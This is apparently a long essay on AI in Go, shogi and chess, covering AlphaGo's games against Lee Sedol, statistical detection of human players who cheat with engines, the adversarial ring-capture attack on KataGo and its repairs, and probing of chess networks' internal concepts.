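A player who counts in points sees Black give up eight points by choosing the quiet move. AlphaGo would choose it because Black then loses two games in a hundred instead of ten.

This looks like caution, and in the example it has the same effect. But some slack moves did not make the win any safer, because a program that ignores the margin rates a 1.5-point win as highly as a 3.5-point win.

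The speaker in the documentary thinks players have learned from AlphaGo, because they had been using the score to estimate the chance of winning. For people, this works fairly well. A player who leads by 1.5 points loses the game with one two-point mistake, while a player who leads by 11.5 can make several and still win. AlphaGo made few mistakes late in the game, so it could safely rely on smaller leads than most people could.

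Graepel agreed with the commentators that a slow-looking move was "a little giveaway" that AlphaGo rated its chances highly. Viewers who knew what the program maximised could now treat a move that had only looked lazy before as a clue to its evaluation. They still had to distinguish such moves from real mistakes, and the fourth game showed how hard that could be.

### Move 78

Lee played White in the fourth game, on 13 March. By the middle game, AlphaGo had a potentially large territory in the centre. After thinking for a long time, Lee played move 78, a wedge (a stone placed between two opposing stones), in the middle of that area.

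The Chinese professional Gu Li called Lee's move 78 in game four a divine move. The developers found after the game that AlphaGo had given it a probability of 0.007 per cent, or about 1 in 14,000. Google rounded this to 1 in 10,000 in its statement after the match, the same figure as for AlphaGo's move 37. Lee reportedly said it was the only move he could see. He was apparently not trying to be original, which weakens the argument that move 37 was not creative because AlphaGo did not seek novelty.

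Redmond called the wedge brilliant on the day. By the next morning he had gone over the game carefully and was convinced that the move didn't work, as he told his fellow commentator in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016). KataGo's later review in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) supports him, with AlphaGo, playing Black, still comfortably ahead after the wedge. Lee won because AlphaGo replied badly.

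During the game, Hassabis posted that AlphaGo had made a mistake on move 79, thought it was doing well, and realised its error only on move 87. He then explained that "thought" and "realisation" referred to the output of the value network, which was about 70 per cent at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87, as WGBH (2016) reported. Because he tied both words to the network's output, his claim is easier to check than most statements about a program's mind.

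WGBH took this to mean that AlphaGo had overestimated its chances because it had not grasped the importance of Lee's move. Redmond's analysis suggests that Black was still winning after the wedge and lost the advantage with the reply. Both can be true because the value network had learned from the results of self-play. It predicted how a game between players like AlphaGo would go, and its estimate could be too high even in a position that a better player would win.

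### What spectators made of the collapse

AlphaGo's next moves baffled almost everyone. In the documentary, one commentator says he doesn't know what the program is trying to do, and another asks whether someone has clicked in the wrong place. Lee looked confused too. Huang, sitting opposite him, thought AlphaGo had gone crazy.

In DeepMind's control room, somebody suggested that the program might have a master plan. A colleague rejected the idea because AlphaGo's evaluation did not support it. The commentators did not have that evaluation, and they were used to seeing AlphaGo's strange moves turn out well, so they had some reason to suspect a hidden purpose. The worst-looking moves seem to have come after AlphaGo's position was already badly damaged, when its estimated chance of winning was falling. That estimate was around 45 per cent at one point and 18.2 per cent shortly before AlphaGo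 resigned.

The rule behind the slack moves may also explain some of these moves. A program that ignores the margin will choose a crude trap with a 6 per cent chance of winning over sound play with a 5 per cent chance, even though the trap usually makes the defeat heavier. Forcing moves can also delay a loss beyond the depth of the search, as with the useless sacrifices that Kimura noticed in shogi programs.

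Players on a Go forum, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, pointed to the low probability of the wedge. This explains why AlphaGo had hardly prepared for it, but not why it replied badly on move 79. A position several moves ahead receives only a fraction of the search, so the search may never reach a move with odds of 1 in 14,000. But once Lee had played the wedge, AlphaGo could devote its whole search to answering it, and it still replied badly.

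According to beSUCCESS, a Korean technology site, Silver thought that self-play had left AlphaGo with "holes in its knowledge" and that a strong player could push it into one. The team had known about this danger before the match. Fan had found a serious weakness in practice games, and one developer described positions in which AlphaGo could be "completely delusional" about whether its stones were alive. In June, Huang explained the weakness behind the fourth game and how the team had repaired it, according to Wikipedia's article on AlphaGo.

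After Lee's win, the Korean commentator Song Taegon said that Lee seemed able to read AlphaGo better. Lee had at least found the kind of position in which AlphaGo played badly, whether or not he understood why. He could not repeat this in the fifth game.

### The blunder that may not have been one

Lee asked to play Black in the last game. He began by taking territory, much as he had in the fourth. AlphaGo then got into a fight on the left, made an exchange with moves 58 and 59, and lost a whole group of stones in what looked like another collapse.

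Fan checked the data and found that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning had barely changed. He concluded that it had not been confused the way it was in the fourth game. The dead stones later helped White on another part of the board. The estimate rose from 56 per cent at move 26 to more than 70 per cent by move 68 and 92 per cent at move 144.

However, a steady estimate is weak evidence that a move was sound, because the value network's output had also stayed high in the fourth game while AlphaGo was making its mistake. The developers understood this and spent the fifth game worrying that AlphaGo was wrong about the position, although at one point it estimated its chances at 91 per cent. They admitted afterwards that none of them knew Go well enough to judge. AlphaGo's win is better evidence that losing the group was not a disaster, but Fan thought the program had missed a chance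 to decide the game early.

Fan also thought that the apparent blunder had affected Lee. On move 79 Lee turned back to make his group safe, when in Fan's view he would have pushed out into the centre nine times out of ten. Fan thought this was mainly because Lee felt superior after the gains on the left. If Fan was right, Lee's mistaken impression of AlphaGo contributed to his loss, but Fan was guessing at what Lee was thinking.

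Fan wrote that AlphaGo's attack just before this would have taken "immense courage" from a human player, because White would have been in deep trouble if it had failed. He thought that the program's "constant, unfeeling rhythm" might be the hardest thing about playing it. The clock times in his commentary give some support to his impression of a constant rhythm, since AlphaGo's pace was steadier than Lee's, at least on average. Over five stretches of the first 106 moves, AlphaGo's average time per move ranged from 0.8 to 1.5 minutes, and Lee's from 0.6 to 2.4.

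### How the descriptions changed

Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost to a newer version of AlphaGo in Wuzhen in May 2017. He said AlphaGo had played "pretty close to human beings" the year before but now played like "the God of Go" (Fortune, 2017). The newer version was much stronger, so part of the change was in the program. But the 2016 version, which he remembered as close to human, had played a 37th move that commentators had thought no human would play. After a year of studying that version's games, and with a stronger one to compare it with, a professional could find it much less alien.

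Lee's descriptions changed in a different way. In an interview for Google Korea in March 2024, he said that AlphaGo had none of what Go players call "game rhythm". According to The Asia Business Daily, he compared playing it to hitting a tennis ball against a wall and said that it had played so well that he felt alienated. His reported remarks after the second game and his comment on move 37 contain nothing similar.

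The result and its consequences may have led Lee to remember a colder opponent than the one he faced. He retired in 2019, partly because of AlphaGo. According to Kim, in *Lee Sedol*, he said on a television programme in 2020 that his one win was down to luck. In a 2024 interview quoted by The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*, he said that losing had meant "my entire world was collapsing".

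Other evidence suggests that the impression was not just a product of memory. Fan compared AlphaGo to a wall within months of his own match, and he remarked on its unfeeling rhythm in a commentary on Lee's games. In the documentary he says that human players exchange feelings across the board, but that with AlphaGo "you can feel nothing" and begin to doubt your own moves. Lee had said before the first game that he would miss an opponent's visual cues. This expectation may have shaped what he noticed during the match as well as what he remembered.

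Lee's descriptions of AlphaGo as creative and as a wall don't contradict each other. His essay calling it creative appeared in the same month as the interview about the wall. He called AlphaGo creative because of its moves, and spoke of a wall to describe sitting opposite a program that showed no reactions. Google was involved in both the essay and the interview, which may have encouraged him to be generous, but he still made the less flattering remark. Most likely he had both impressions in 2016, and the impression of a wall came to matter more to him as he thought about what he had lost.

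His talks and interviews in 2026 were mostly about AI's effects on Go and on him. He told Financial News (2026), a Korean newspaper, that he had learned Go as an art without right answers, but that players now study with what is practically an answer sheet. He had wanted to show other players new paths, and his profession lost its meaning for him when his task became understanding and following AI. He also regretted that he had known so little about AI in 2016 and prepared so poorly. He thought the match might otherwise have gone quite differently, which is a more hopeful view of his chances than his remark about luck.

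In a lecture that July, he said that AI has overwhelming ability within a limited domain, while people set the direction and the philosophy, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026). He also said that AI had widened the gap between the best professionals and the rest because the best made better use of it. In September he drew a more encouraging lesson from Go, saying that people's ability rises quickly as they understand AI better and learn from it, Financial News reported.

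## When players suspect a program behind a human opponent

A standard gaming computer can now play Go at a superhuman level, as Egri-Nagy and Törmänen noted in 2020, and a phone is enough for chess or shogi. A player who loses to a series of excellent moves may therefore wonder whether a program chose them. In 1997 Kasparov suspected that a person was helping his machine opponent. Since then, strong players have accused human opponents of secretly using programs, and investigators have looked into some of the accusations.

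### The Miura affair

In October 2016, Miura Hiroyuki, a 9-dan shogi professional, was about to challenge Watanabe Akira for the Ryuo title. He had lost to a program in the 2013 match and apologised for failing in his duty to beat it. Other professionals now suspected him of using a program to choose his moves. Quartz reported that he had repeatedly left the room during play, and that they thought he might be checking moves on his phone. Some had also compared his moves with a program's and found that they matched unusually often.

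Miura denied cheating. On 12 October, three days before the title match, the Japan Shogi Association announced that he would not play. It said he had felt unable to play while people doubted him. The association suspended him until the end of the year and gave his place to Maruyama Tadahisa.

An outside panel led by a former prosecutor general reported in December that it had found no evidence of cheating. One opponent remembered Miura being away for about half an hour, but video of the game showed no such absence. Miura's devices held no trace of cheating either. The rate at which his moves matched a program's varied from one run of the analysis to the next, and professionals who were not under suspicion had similar rates. The panel still thought the association had little choice but to suspend him, because the match was about to start and the doubts were unresolved.

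The opponent's mistake about the absence is striking because he had witnessed the absence himself rather than inferred it from the moves. He may have remembered an ordinary break as a long one because he had come to suspect Miura, though nobody can know this.

The affair damaged the association more than it changed the rules, which the association was already revising. FIDE, the international chess federation, had banned phones from playing venues in 2014, but shogi players could still look at theirs during breaks. From December 2016, they had to leave their phones in lockers and stay in the building during a game. The association's president, Tanigawa Koji, resigned in January 2017 and later said that earlier rules could have prevented the trouble. Members voted out three other directors in February, and the association reached a settlement with Miura in May. Habu said that shogi had always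 relied on the belief that people are basically good, and that this might no longer be enough.

### How statistical detection works

Investigators measure agreement by running a program over a game and counting how often the player chose the move it ranked first. The count means little by itself, since even a beginner will play the program's top move when only one recapture makes sense. Investigators therefore try to leave out forced moves and well-known openings. They also need to know how often an honest player of the same strength would choose the program's top move in similar positions.

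Suppose that an honest player matches the program's choice on 50 per cent of moves, and that each move is independent of the others. The player then has about a 1 in 4 chance of matching at least 60 per cent of moves over 20 moves, but only about a 1 in 350 chance over 200 moves. A single game therefore rarely provides enough moves for a firm conclusion.

A cheat can lower the agreement rate by sometimes playing the program's second choice, which may be almost as good. This does less to hide a low average loss per move, which measures how much worse the player's moves are than the program's. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who advises FIDE on cheating, uses both measures. He uses a player's rating to estimate the agreement and loss to expect in the positions that arose, then calculates how unusual the actual figures are.

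For Go, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen use KataGo's estimate of the final score. They define the effect of a move *a* as

δ(a) = μ(after) − μ(before)

where μ is the player's expected lead in points. A player who is 3.0 points ahead before a move and 2.4 points ahead after it has made a move with an effect of −0.6. They prefer points to the chance of winning because the same one-point mistake might lower that chance by 5 percentage points early in the game and by 50 near the end.

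They tried this on four online games. In the one they thought was honest, both players' moves had an average effect of about −0.65, and the lead changed hands several times. In another, they thought both players were using a program. The averages were −0.25 and −0.20, which they believed even the world's best player would struggle to match. In a game against a professional, Black averaged −0.16 up to move 61, and Black's chance of winning hardly dropped. It had reached 98 per cent by then, and after that Black's moves became less efficient, much like AlphaGo's slack moves in 2016.

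These judgements are plausible, but nobody confirmed them. Safe play by a leader is also weak evidence on its own, since Kimura observed that most humans who are ahead prefer a slow, clear win. The method has had one confirmed success, when Egri-Nagy and Törmänen used it in a real online tournament and caught a player who then confessed.

Timing can be better evidence of how a player chose the moves than the moves themselves. Someone who enters each position into a program and waits for the answer may take about five seconds over every move, whether it is obvious or very difficult. An honest player can find excellent moves but is unlikely to find them all at the same speed. But a careful cheat can vary the timing and add a few mistakes. A sudden rise in a player's wins is another clue, but Egri-Nagy and Törmänen note that it may never expose someone who consults a program only occasionally.

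They also doubt that a computer should ever decide such cases alone. They cite chess research showing that some historic games would fail a cheating test, although no player at the time could have used a program.

### How many of the accused are innocent

When few players cheat, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate can flag more honest players than cheats. Suppose a website tests 10,000 players, 1 in 100 of whom cheats, and the test detects every cheat. It flags 100 cheats but also 495 of the 9,900 honest players, so 83 per cent of the 595 flagged players are innocent.

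The result depends heavily on how common cheating is among the people tested and on how strict the test is:

| Cheats among those tested | Honest players flagged | Cheats caught | Share of the accused who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | All | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 80% | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 50% | 2% |
| 1 in 3 | 5% | All | 9% |

A very strict test protects honest players but misses many cheats. The same 5 per cent test is much more convincing when other evidence already gives good reason to suspect someone.

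An expert's suspicion may add little to the test's result, because the two tend to be wrong about the same honest players. An honest player who has an exceptionally good day will agree with a program more often and will also look suspicious to the opponent. Suppose an expert recognises every cheat but, like the test, wrongly suspects 5 per cent of honest players. If the expert's errors were unrelated to the test's, only about 25 honest players in 10,000 would fail both, and 20 per cent of those accused on both grounds would be innocent. If the errors always fell on the same players, 83 per cent of the accused would be innocent, the same share as with the test alone.

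In the case against Miura, players who already found his moves suspicious looked for agreement between those moves and a program's. Any unusually good moves would have added to both the suspicion and the agreement.

### Carlsen and Niemann

On 4 September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world chess champion, lost to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament and hinted that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted to cheating in online games as a teenager but denied ever cheating in person.

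In a public statement on 26 September, Carlsen wrote that Niemann had not seemed tense or even fully focused in critical positions, while outplaying him with the black pieces as only a handful of players could. The remark implies that a person working out difficult moves usually looks it. But some people don't show their nerves, and a player can also be relaxed because he knows the position from his preparation. Niemann said he had looked at the opening that same day.

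Carlsen had also suspected Niemann beforehand. In the same statement, he said he had considered pulling out before the tournament, when he learned that Niemann would be playing. He would probably have paid less attention to a trusted opponent's expression, or explained it differently.

The evidence that Niemann cheated online was much stronger than the evidence that he cheated in person. In October 2022 Chess.com reported that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. Regan estimated about 32 to 55, according to Cynical Times' *Chess Drama Unveiled*. Chess.com had an interest in the dispute, since it was buying Carlsen's company and Niemann sued both Chess.com and Carlsen. But even Regan's lower figure is substantial. KEYT reported that FIDE's investigators found some of the cheating had taken place in rated games, whereas Niemann had spoken of unrated ones.

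The investigators also examined 13 tournaments that Niemann had played in person over three years and found no statistical evidence of cheating. His results varied as expected for a player of his strength. According to Schulz's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros*, Carlsen considered the investigation incomplete because Niemann had declined to provide information during the lawsuit. He had a point, and statistics could easily miss help with one or two moves. But they could miss it for any strong player, so this is not evidence against Niemann in particular.

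FIDE's disciplinary chamber cleared Carlsen of making a reckless accusation and of two other charges. It fined him 10,000 euros for withdrawing without a valid reason, because he should have complained to the organisers in confidence. According to FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case*, the chamber called this "an in-between situation", since it thought his suspicion reasonable although Niemann turned out not to have cheated over the board.

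The chamber relied on Niemann's confession and the Chess.com report. Neither concerned how Niemann looked during the game, and the report appeared only after Carlsen had withdrawn. Carlsen was thus right to think that Niemann had cheated more than he admitted, at least online, but this is weak evidence that he read Niemann's face correctly in St Louis.

### Kramnik's accusations

Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, relied more on numbers than on impressions. From late 2023 he published statistics about named players in Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly online tournament, which he sometimes called "Cheating Tuesdays". He pointed to winning streaks, high accuracy and high performance ratings (estimates of a player's strength from a set of results). He maintained that he was asking for investigations and had not accused anyone.

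A winning streak can look impossible when it is not. If a player wins 85 per cent of games, each independently of the last, the chance of winning the next 40 in a row is about 1 in 670. But over 10,000 games, which a keen online player can play in a few years, we should expect about two streaks of at least that length. Someone who searches many players' records for the most surprising results will find even longer ones.

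FIDE's Fair Play Commission asked experts to check Kramnik's claims. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, applied what he took to be Kramnik's parameters to the 50 leading blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks consistent with normal variation. Regan found no evidence of cheating in the Titled Tuesday games of Hikaru Nakamura or Daniel Naroditsky, two of the players Kramnik had singled out. Kramnik replied that the experts had misunderstood him. He said he looked for "overperforming streaks", not just runs of wins. But he had not fully disclosed his method, and he refused to answer the investigators' questions because he disputed their authority.

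In July 2026 a three-member disciplinary chamber unanimously found Kramnik guilty of cyberbullying and of failing to act as a role model. A majority also found him guilty of other charges, including reckless accusations, according to FIDE's *Decision Case no. 12/2025* (2026). The chamber banned him for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do twelve months of unpaid work for the chess community.

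The chamber did not decide whether Kramnik's method works. Because he had withheld parts of it, the experts could not show conclusively that it was unreliable. The majority held that an unvalidated method was not good enough for naming people in public, whatever its value as grounds for a private inquiry. The chair, Khaled Arfa, disagreed about the reckless accusations. He argued that publishing statistics is not an accusation, and that Kramnik had acceptable grounds because other leading players had voiced similar concerns. Those concerns supported the view that cheating was common in Titled Tuesday, but the majority required evidence about each player named.

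Kramnik appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which set a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). He has also sued FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000.

The suspicions did harm that later statistical analysis could not undo. The Czech grandmaster David Navara described panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, which he linked to Kramnik's statements. Kramnik denied accusing him and said that Navara had misunderstood a post. Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. The Fair Play Commission did not suggest that the allegations had caused his death, but friends described how badly they had affected him. Firstpost reported that he said in his last online broadcast, "if I start doing well, people assume the worst of intentions".

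### How far to trust an expert's suspicion

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen believe that experienced Go players can recognise a superhuman opponent, because strong players judge strength quickly and reliably. This is plausible when a program plays every move. They also write that strong players' gut feelings are the only direct evidence of online cheating, apart from rare confessions. So there are few confirmed cases to test how reliable these feelings are.

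An expert may also be right that a player's moves resemble a program's and still be wrong to conclude that the player cheated. The player may have had an unusually good day, or learned the moves from a program at home, which the rules allow. Since so many professionals now prepare with programs, a move that once looked like a program's may just come from study.

Absences from the board are no more conclusive. The Ukrainian-born grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko drew suspicion at a Spanish team event in October 2024 by leaving the board often, and officials found a phone hidden in a toilet. FIDE's appeal chamber later confirmed his guilt and imposed a three-year ban, with one year suspended. Miura's opponents had noticed similar behaviour, and the two cases differed only in the physical evidence.

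Experts have little opportunity to get better at detecting hidden programs. A player who never learns the truth about the opponents he suspects cannot find out how often those suspicions are wrong. The few cheats who are caught are also easier to remember than honest opponents whom nobody investigated. Nakamichi's blind test of shogi players could expose such errors because he knew who had played each game. One of the professionals he tested tended to mistake people for programs.

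## The Go positions that KataGo misjudged

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen's test for cheating at Go relies on KataGo's estimates of who is ahead, which are usually very good. But in 2022 researchers trained a program that played like a beginner and still beat KataGo almost every time. It won because KataGo misjudged one rare kind of position and lost large groups of stones it could easily have saved.

### How KataGo became an authority

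David Wu, a computer scientist in New York, published KataGo as open-source software in 2019. It learns by self-play and chooses moves much as AlphaGo Zero did. Wu also trained its network to predict the score and the owner of each point at the end of the game. These predictions made KataGo popular for analysis, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*.

Amateurs and professionals now study with KataGo, as Husna and Müller (2025) note in *Analysing KATAGO*. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that weaker players are far too confident that a move is right if KataGo agrees with it. The best professionals are more critical. Morse said that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, sometimes dismisses a KataGo recommendation as an error.

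Players also credited KataGo with understanding. In *a rare katago l&d issue* (2021), where "l&d" means life and death (whether a group can escape capture), an amateur dan player recalled that KataGo had come to "understand" a strange standoff in which neither side can capture the other. KataGo had scored a group in this standoff as dead until the players filled all the neutral points, but from about January 2021 it scored the position correctly.

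### A beginner that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

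The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early under a scoring rule made for computers. Many Go players were unimpressed. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second attacker, which won by capturing stones. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The second attacker is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, beat it convincingly, according to the team's *Human games* page. It ranked about 17 kyu after more than 2,300 games on an online server.

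### One game, step by step

A group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. Wang and colleagues analysed a game in which KataGo played Black, with 1,600 visits a move, and the attacker played White.

White opened badly, and KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. On move 20 White began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead, meaning White could not save it. White played most of its other stones near the edges and left the centre to Black.

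On move 74 White began to use the dead group. Black's stones had begun to loop around it, and over the next hundred moves White built a second barrier around the outside. The black stones eventually joined in a ring, with white stones both inside and outside.

A ring in this situation risks running out of liberties. Until move 189, Black had simple ways to save it and win by a huge margin, and the researchers thought that even someone who had played for a few months might find one. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring, and with it the game, although play continued for another 109 moves.

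In games like this one, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

### More search, and a human attacker

Giving KataGo more search helped, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
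| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimated that, with only 128 visits per move, this version of KataGo played better than any person. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

Search can correct the network's mistake if it reaches the capture, but the network scores the positions leading to it as safe. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But the attacker had also trained against deeper search and learned to set up the capture more moves in advance. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

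Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used its strategy without help from a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo bot on the same server, and won after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. A professional given nine stones would beat practically any opponent, human or program.

Other players copied the trick from the published games. In the forum discussion *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one of them explained that you only need to surround KataGo's ring from inside and outside. A player there soon reported beating a KataGo bot, though it was limited to 50 visits.

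### A counting rule that almost always works

Wu proposed an explanation in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the attack. In each layer of KataGo's network, a point on the board receives information only from the points next to it, so to count the liberties of a long group, the network must pass partial counts from stone to stone.

Suppose the network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. The total is correct for a line of stones, where the count stops at the end, but in a ring the count returns to the start and goes round again. A black ring with four liberties would then seem to have eight after two laps and twelve after three. If the white stones around it have seven liberties, White is well ahead in the race to capture, but the network's count would put Black ahead.

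Wu estimated that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. Training therefore rarely rewarded the network for learning a more complicated rule that tracks which liberties it has already counted.

The ring itself causes the misjudgement. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but kept the inner stones surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. Wang and colleagues found that swapping the colour of a single stone could have the same effect, even when it hardly changed the real state of the game.

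The idea of a faulty count is more speculative. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know that the network had any concept of life and death, let alone a wrong one. Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!" He had relied mostly on the network's predictions of who would own each point, and on a little unpublished work on its internal activity. He was more than 70 per cent confident in the general explanation.

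### What players could have noticed

Wu wrote that the weakness had already come to light in about 2020 or 2021, when he tested several similar programs and found that they all misjudged rings. In a post quoted by luigi in *Ars Technica article about go*, he said the attacker was simply the first program built to play for such positions. Wang and colleagues had not heard of the weakness until their attacker found it, and apparently nobody had realised that an opponent could use it to win consistently.

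Professionals were unlikely to discover this from their own games. According to Wu, a notable case comes up in top-level play only once every few years.

KataGo nearly always told living groups from dead ones, so players had good reason to think it could. A program that counts each liberty once and one that counts round the group will agree in more than 99.9 per cent of games, so an expert could watch thousands of ordinary games without learning which rule a program follows. To find out, someone has to test the program on a position where the two rules give different answers.

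In 2021, a player wrote that KataGo had come to understand the standoff, after seeing it get a difficult position right. KataGo might have learned the general principle, or a rule that happens to work for that shape.

People in the discussion with Wu disagreed about whether KataGo had almost learned the concept of a liberty or had learned a different concept that closely resembles it. The wording matters less than predicting how KataGo will play. Anyone who credits KataGo with the human concept will wrongly expect it to defend the ring, so the intentional stance fails here.

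### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 Wu began starting about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. He had spent hours adding examples by hand, including pairs that differed only in the number of liberties or eyes. By May 2023 the original attacker could hardly win a game. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

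Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was Wu's method, which by then had been running for longer and used more positions. For the second, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and KataGo then learned to beat the attacker. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a transformer, a type of network in which distant points can exchange information directly. They then trained new attackers against each defence:

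| Defence | KataGo's or the new program's visits | Won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these attackers won by capturing rings. A fifth found a different weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. KataGo could normally capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented this. This attacker won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network with 512 visits, though it did much worse against deeper search.

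The transformer's failure counts against part of Wu's explanation. If rings were a problem only because information travels one point at a time, a transformer should have handled them better. But rings are rare in self-play, which could still explain why both types of network learned a poor rule.

The defences did make new attacks need more computing power than attacks on an undefended KataGo, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's own summary. One attacker beat the network from the nine rounds in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Defending against an attack that stays the same also takes little computing power. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders.

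### Endgame puzzles with known answers

KataGo also makes mistakes when nobody is trying to trick it. Husna and Müller tested it on 22 endgame puzzles from a book by the mathematicians Berlekamp and Wolfe. In each puzzle, White moves first and can win by half a point with perfect play. They compared KataGo with an exact solver, which divides the board into independent areas, works out the value of each and finds the moves that are certain to win.

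KataGo's stronger network solved 58 per cent of the puzzles without search and 74 per cent with 100 visits. With much more search, its success rate rose and then began to fall. In a modified version of one puzzle, it found a winning move after a short search but switched to a losing one after a longer one. Its estimates for the winning and losing moves were about equally high.

KataGo did better on 126 positions taken from perfect play, many of which had several winning moves. With 100 visits, it chose correctly 98.3 per cent of the time. With 500 visits, it kept the win in 90.8 per cent of games when it played such positions out against the solver. A single mistake can lose a game this close, and a player who is right 98.3 per cent of the time will make five correct choices in a row only about 92 per cent of the time.

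These errors are much smaller than losing a ring. KataGo often preferred a simple capture to a move worth slightly more. The study does not compare KataGo with people, so it gives no reason to doubt that KataGo is stronger. But because of these errors, a student should not treat KataGo's choice in a close endgame as proof of the best move, even after a long search.

### Do people have blind spots too?

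Morse was not very impressed by the attacks. "KataGo is just a Go player," he told Lantz, adding that anyone who looks for a strong player's mistakes will find some. He thought looking for such strategies against Shin would be just as uninteresting. Nobody has trained an attacker through millions of games against a copy of a human professional, so we do not know what weaknesses that would reveal.

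A single weakness does not prove that KataGo lacks understanding. Habu said that shogi players have blind spots, and a professional who forgot every game might also keep falling for the same trick. But strong players usually overlook moves that are unfamiliar or hard to calculate, and a beginner could have saved the ring of stones that KataGo lost. The mistake is therefore good evidence that KataGo did not judge the safety of groups the way people do.

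Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". This is a fair description, and it means professionals can keep learning from KataGo in the positions they normally meet.

Morse also said that further training had mostly fixed the obvious weaknesses and that the ring trick no longer works. He may be right about the 2026 networks, but he gave no measurements. The 2023 and 2024 networks also resisted the old attacks, then lost to new ones. Morse believes that KataGo still misjudges many other kinds of position, which may be harder for people to understand than rings.

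The repairs taught KataGo to deal with each version of the ring attack it had trained against, but a new version could still beat it. Over the nine rounds, the attackers changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues write that people find these differences subtle and can defend against all the versions about equally well. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu pointed out that the attack on the transformer was still a ring attack.

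## What researchers found inside chess and Go networks

Wu's idea that KataGo counts the liberties of a ring more than once was a guess, because nobody had worked out how the network counts them. Most claims that a network plans, understands or has intuition are guesses for the same reason. But since 2021, researchers have examined the internal activity of several chess and Go networks and tested some of these claims directly.

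### Probes and interventions

A network processes a position in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A probe is a simple model trained to read a concept from these numbers. Suppose that a layer has only two units and a researcher wants to know whether they reveal that a player has the bishop pair (both bishops, usually an advantage):

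| Position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Bishop pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | Yes |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | No |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | No |

Neither unit alone is enough to detect the bishop pair. But unit 1 minus unit 2 is 0.7 or 0.5 with the bishop pair and 0.1 without it, so a probe with a threshold of 0.3 classifies all four positions correctly. If the probe also works on new positions, the layer carries information about the bishop pair.

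An intervention can test whether the network uses that information. Suppose the network gives a bishop move in position A a probability of 50 per cent. The researcher overwrites unit 1 with 0.3, its value in position D, and lets the later layers run as usual. If the probability drops to 13 per cent, the choice depended on something that unit 1 carried. If it stays at 50 per cent, the network did not need unit 1 for this move, however well the probe worked. However, the altered network may end up in a state that no real position would produce, in which case its behaviour is a poor guide to normal play.

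### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by self-play without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts in its network. They took these concepts from the evaluation formula of an older program, Stockfish 8, and added 116 features of their own, such as forks and pins. Using positions from human games, they trained a separate probe for each concept at each of 20 layers and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

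Many of the probes worked well. The probe that predicted Stockfish's overall score reached more than 0.75 by the tenth layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Another probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard or impossible to read.

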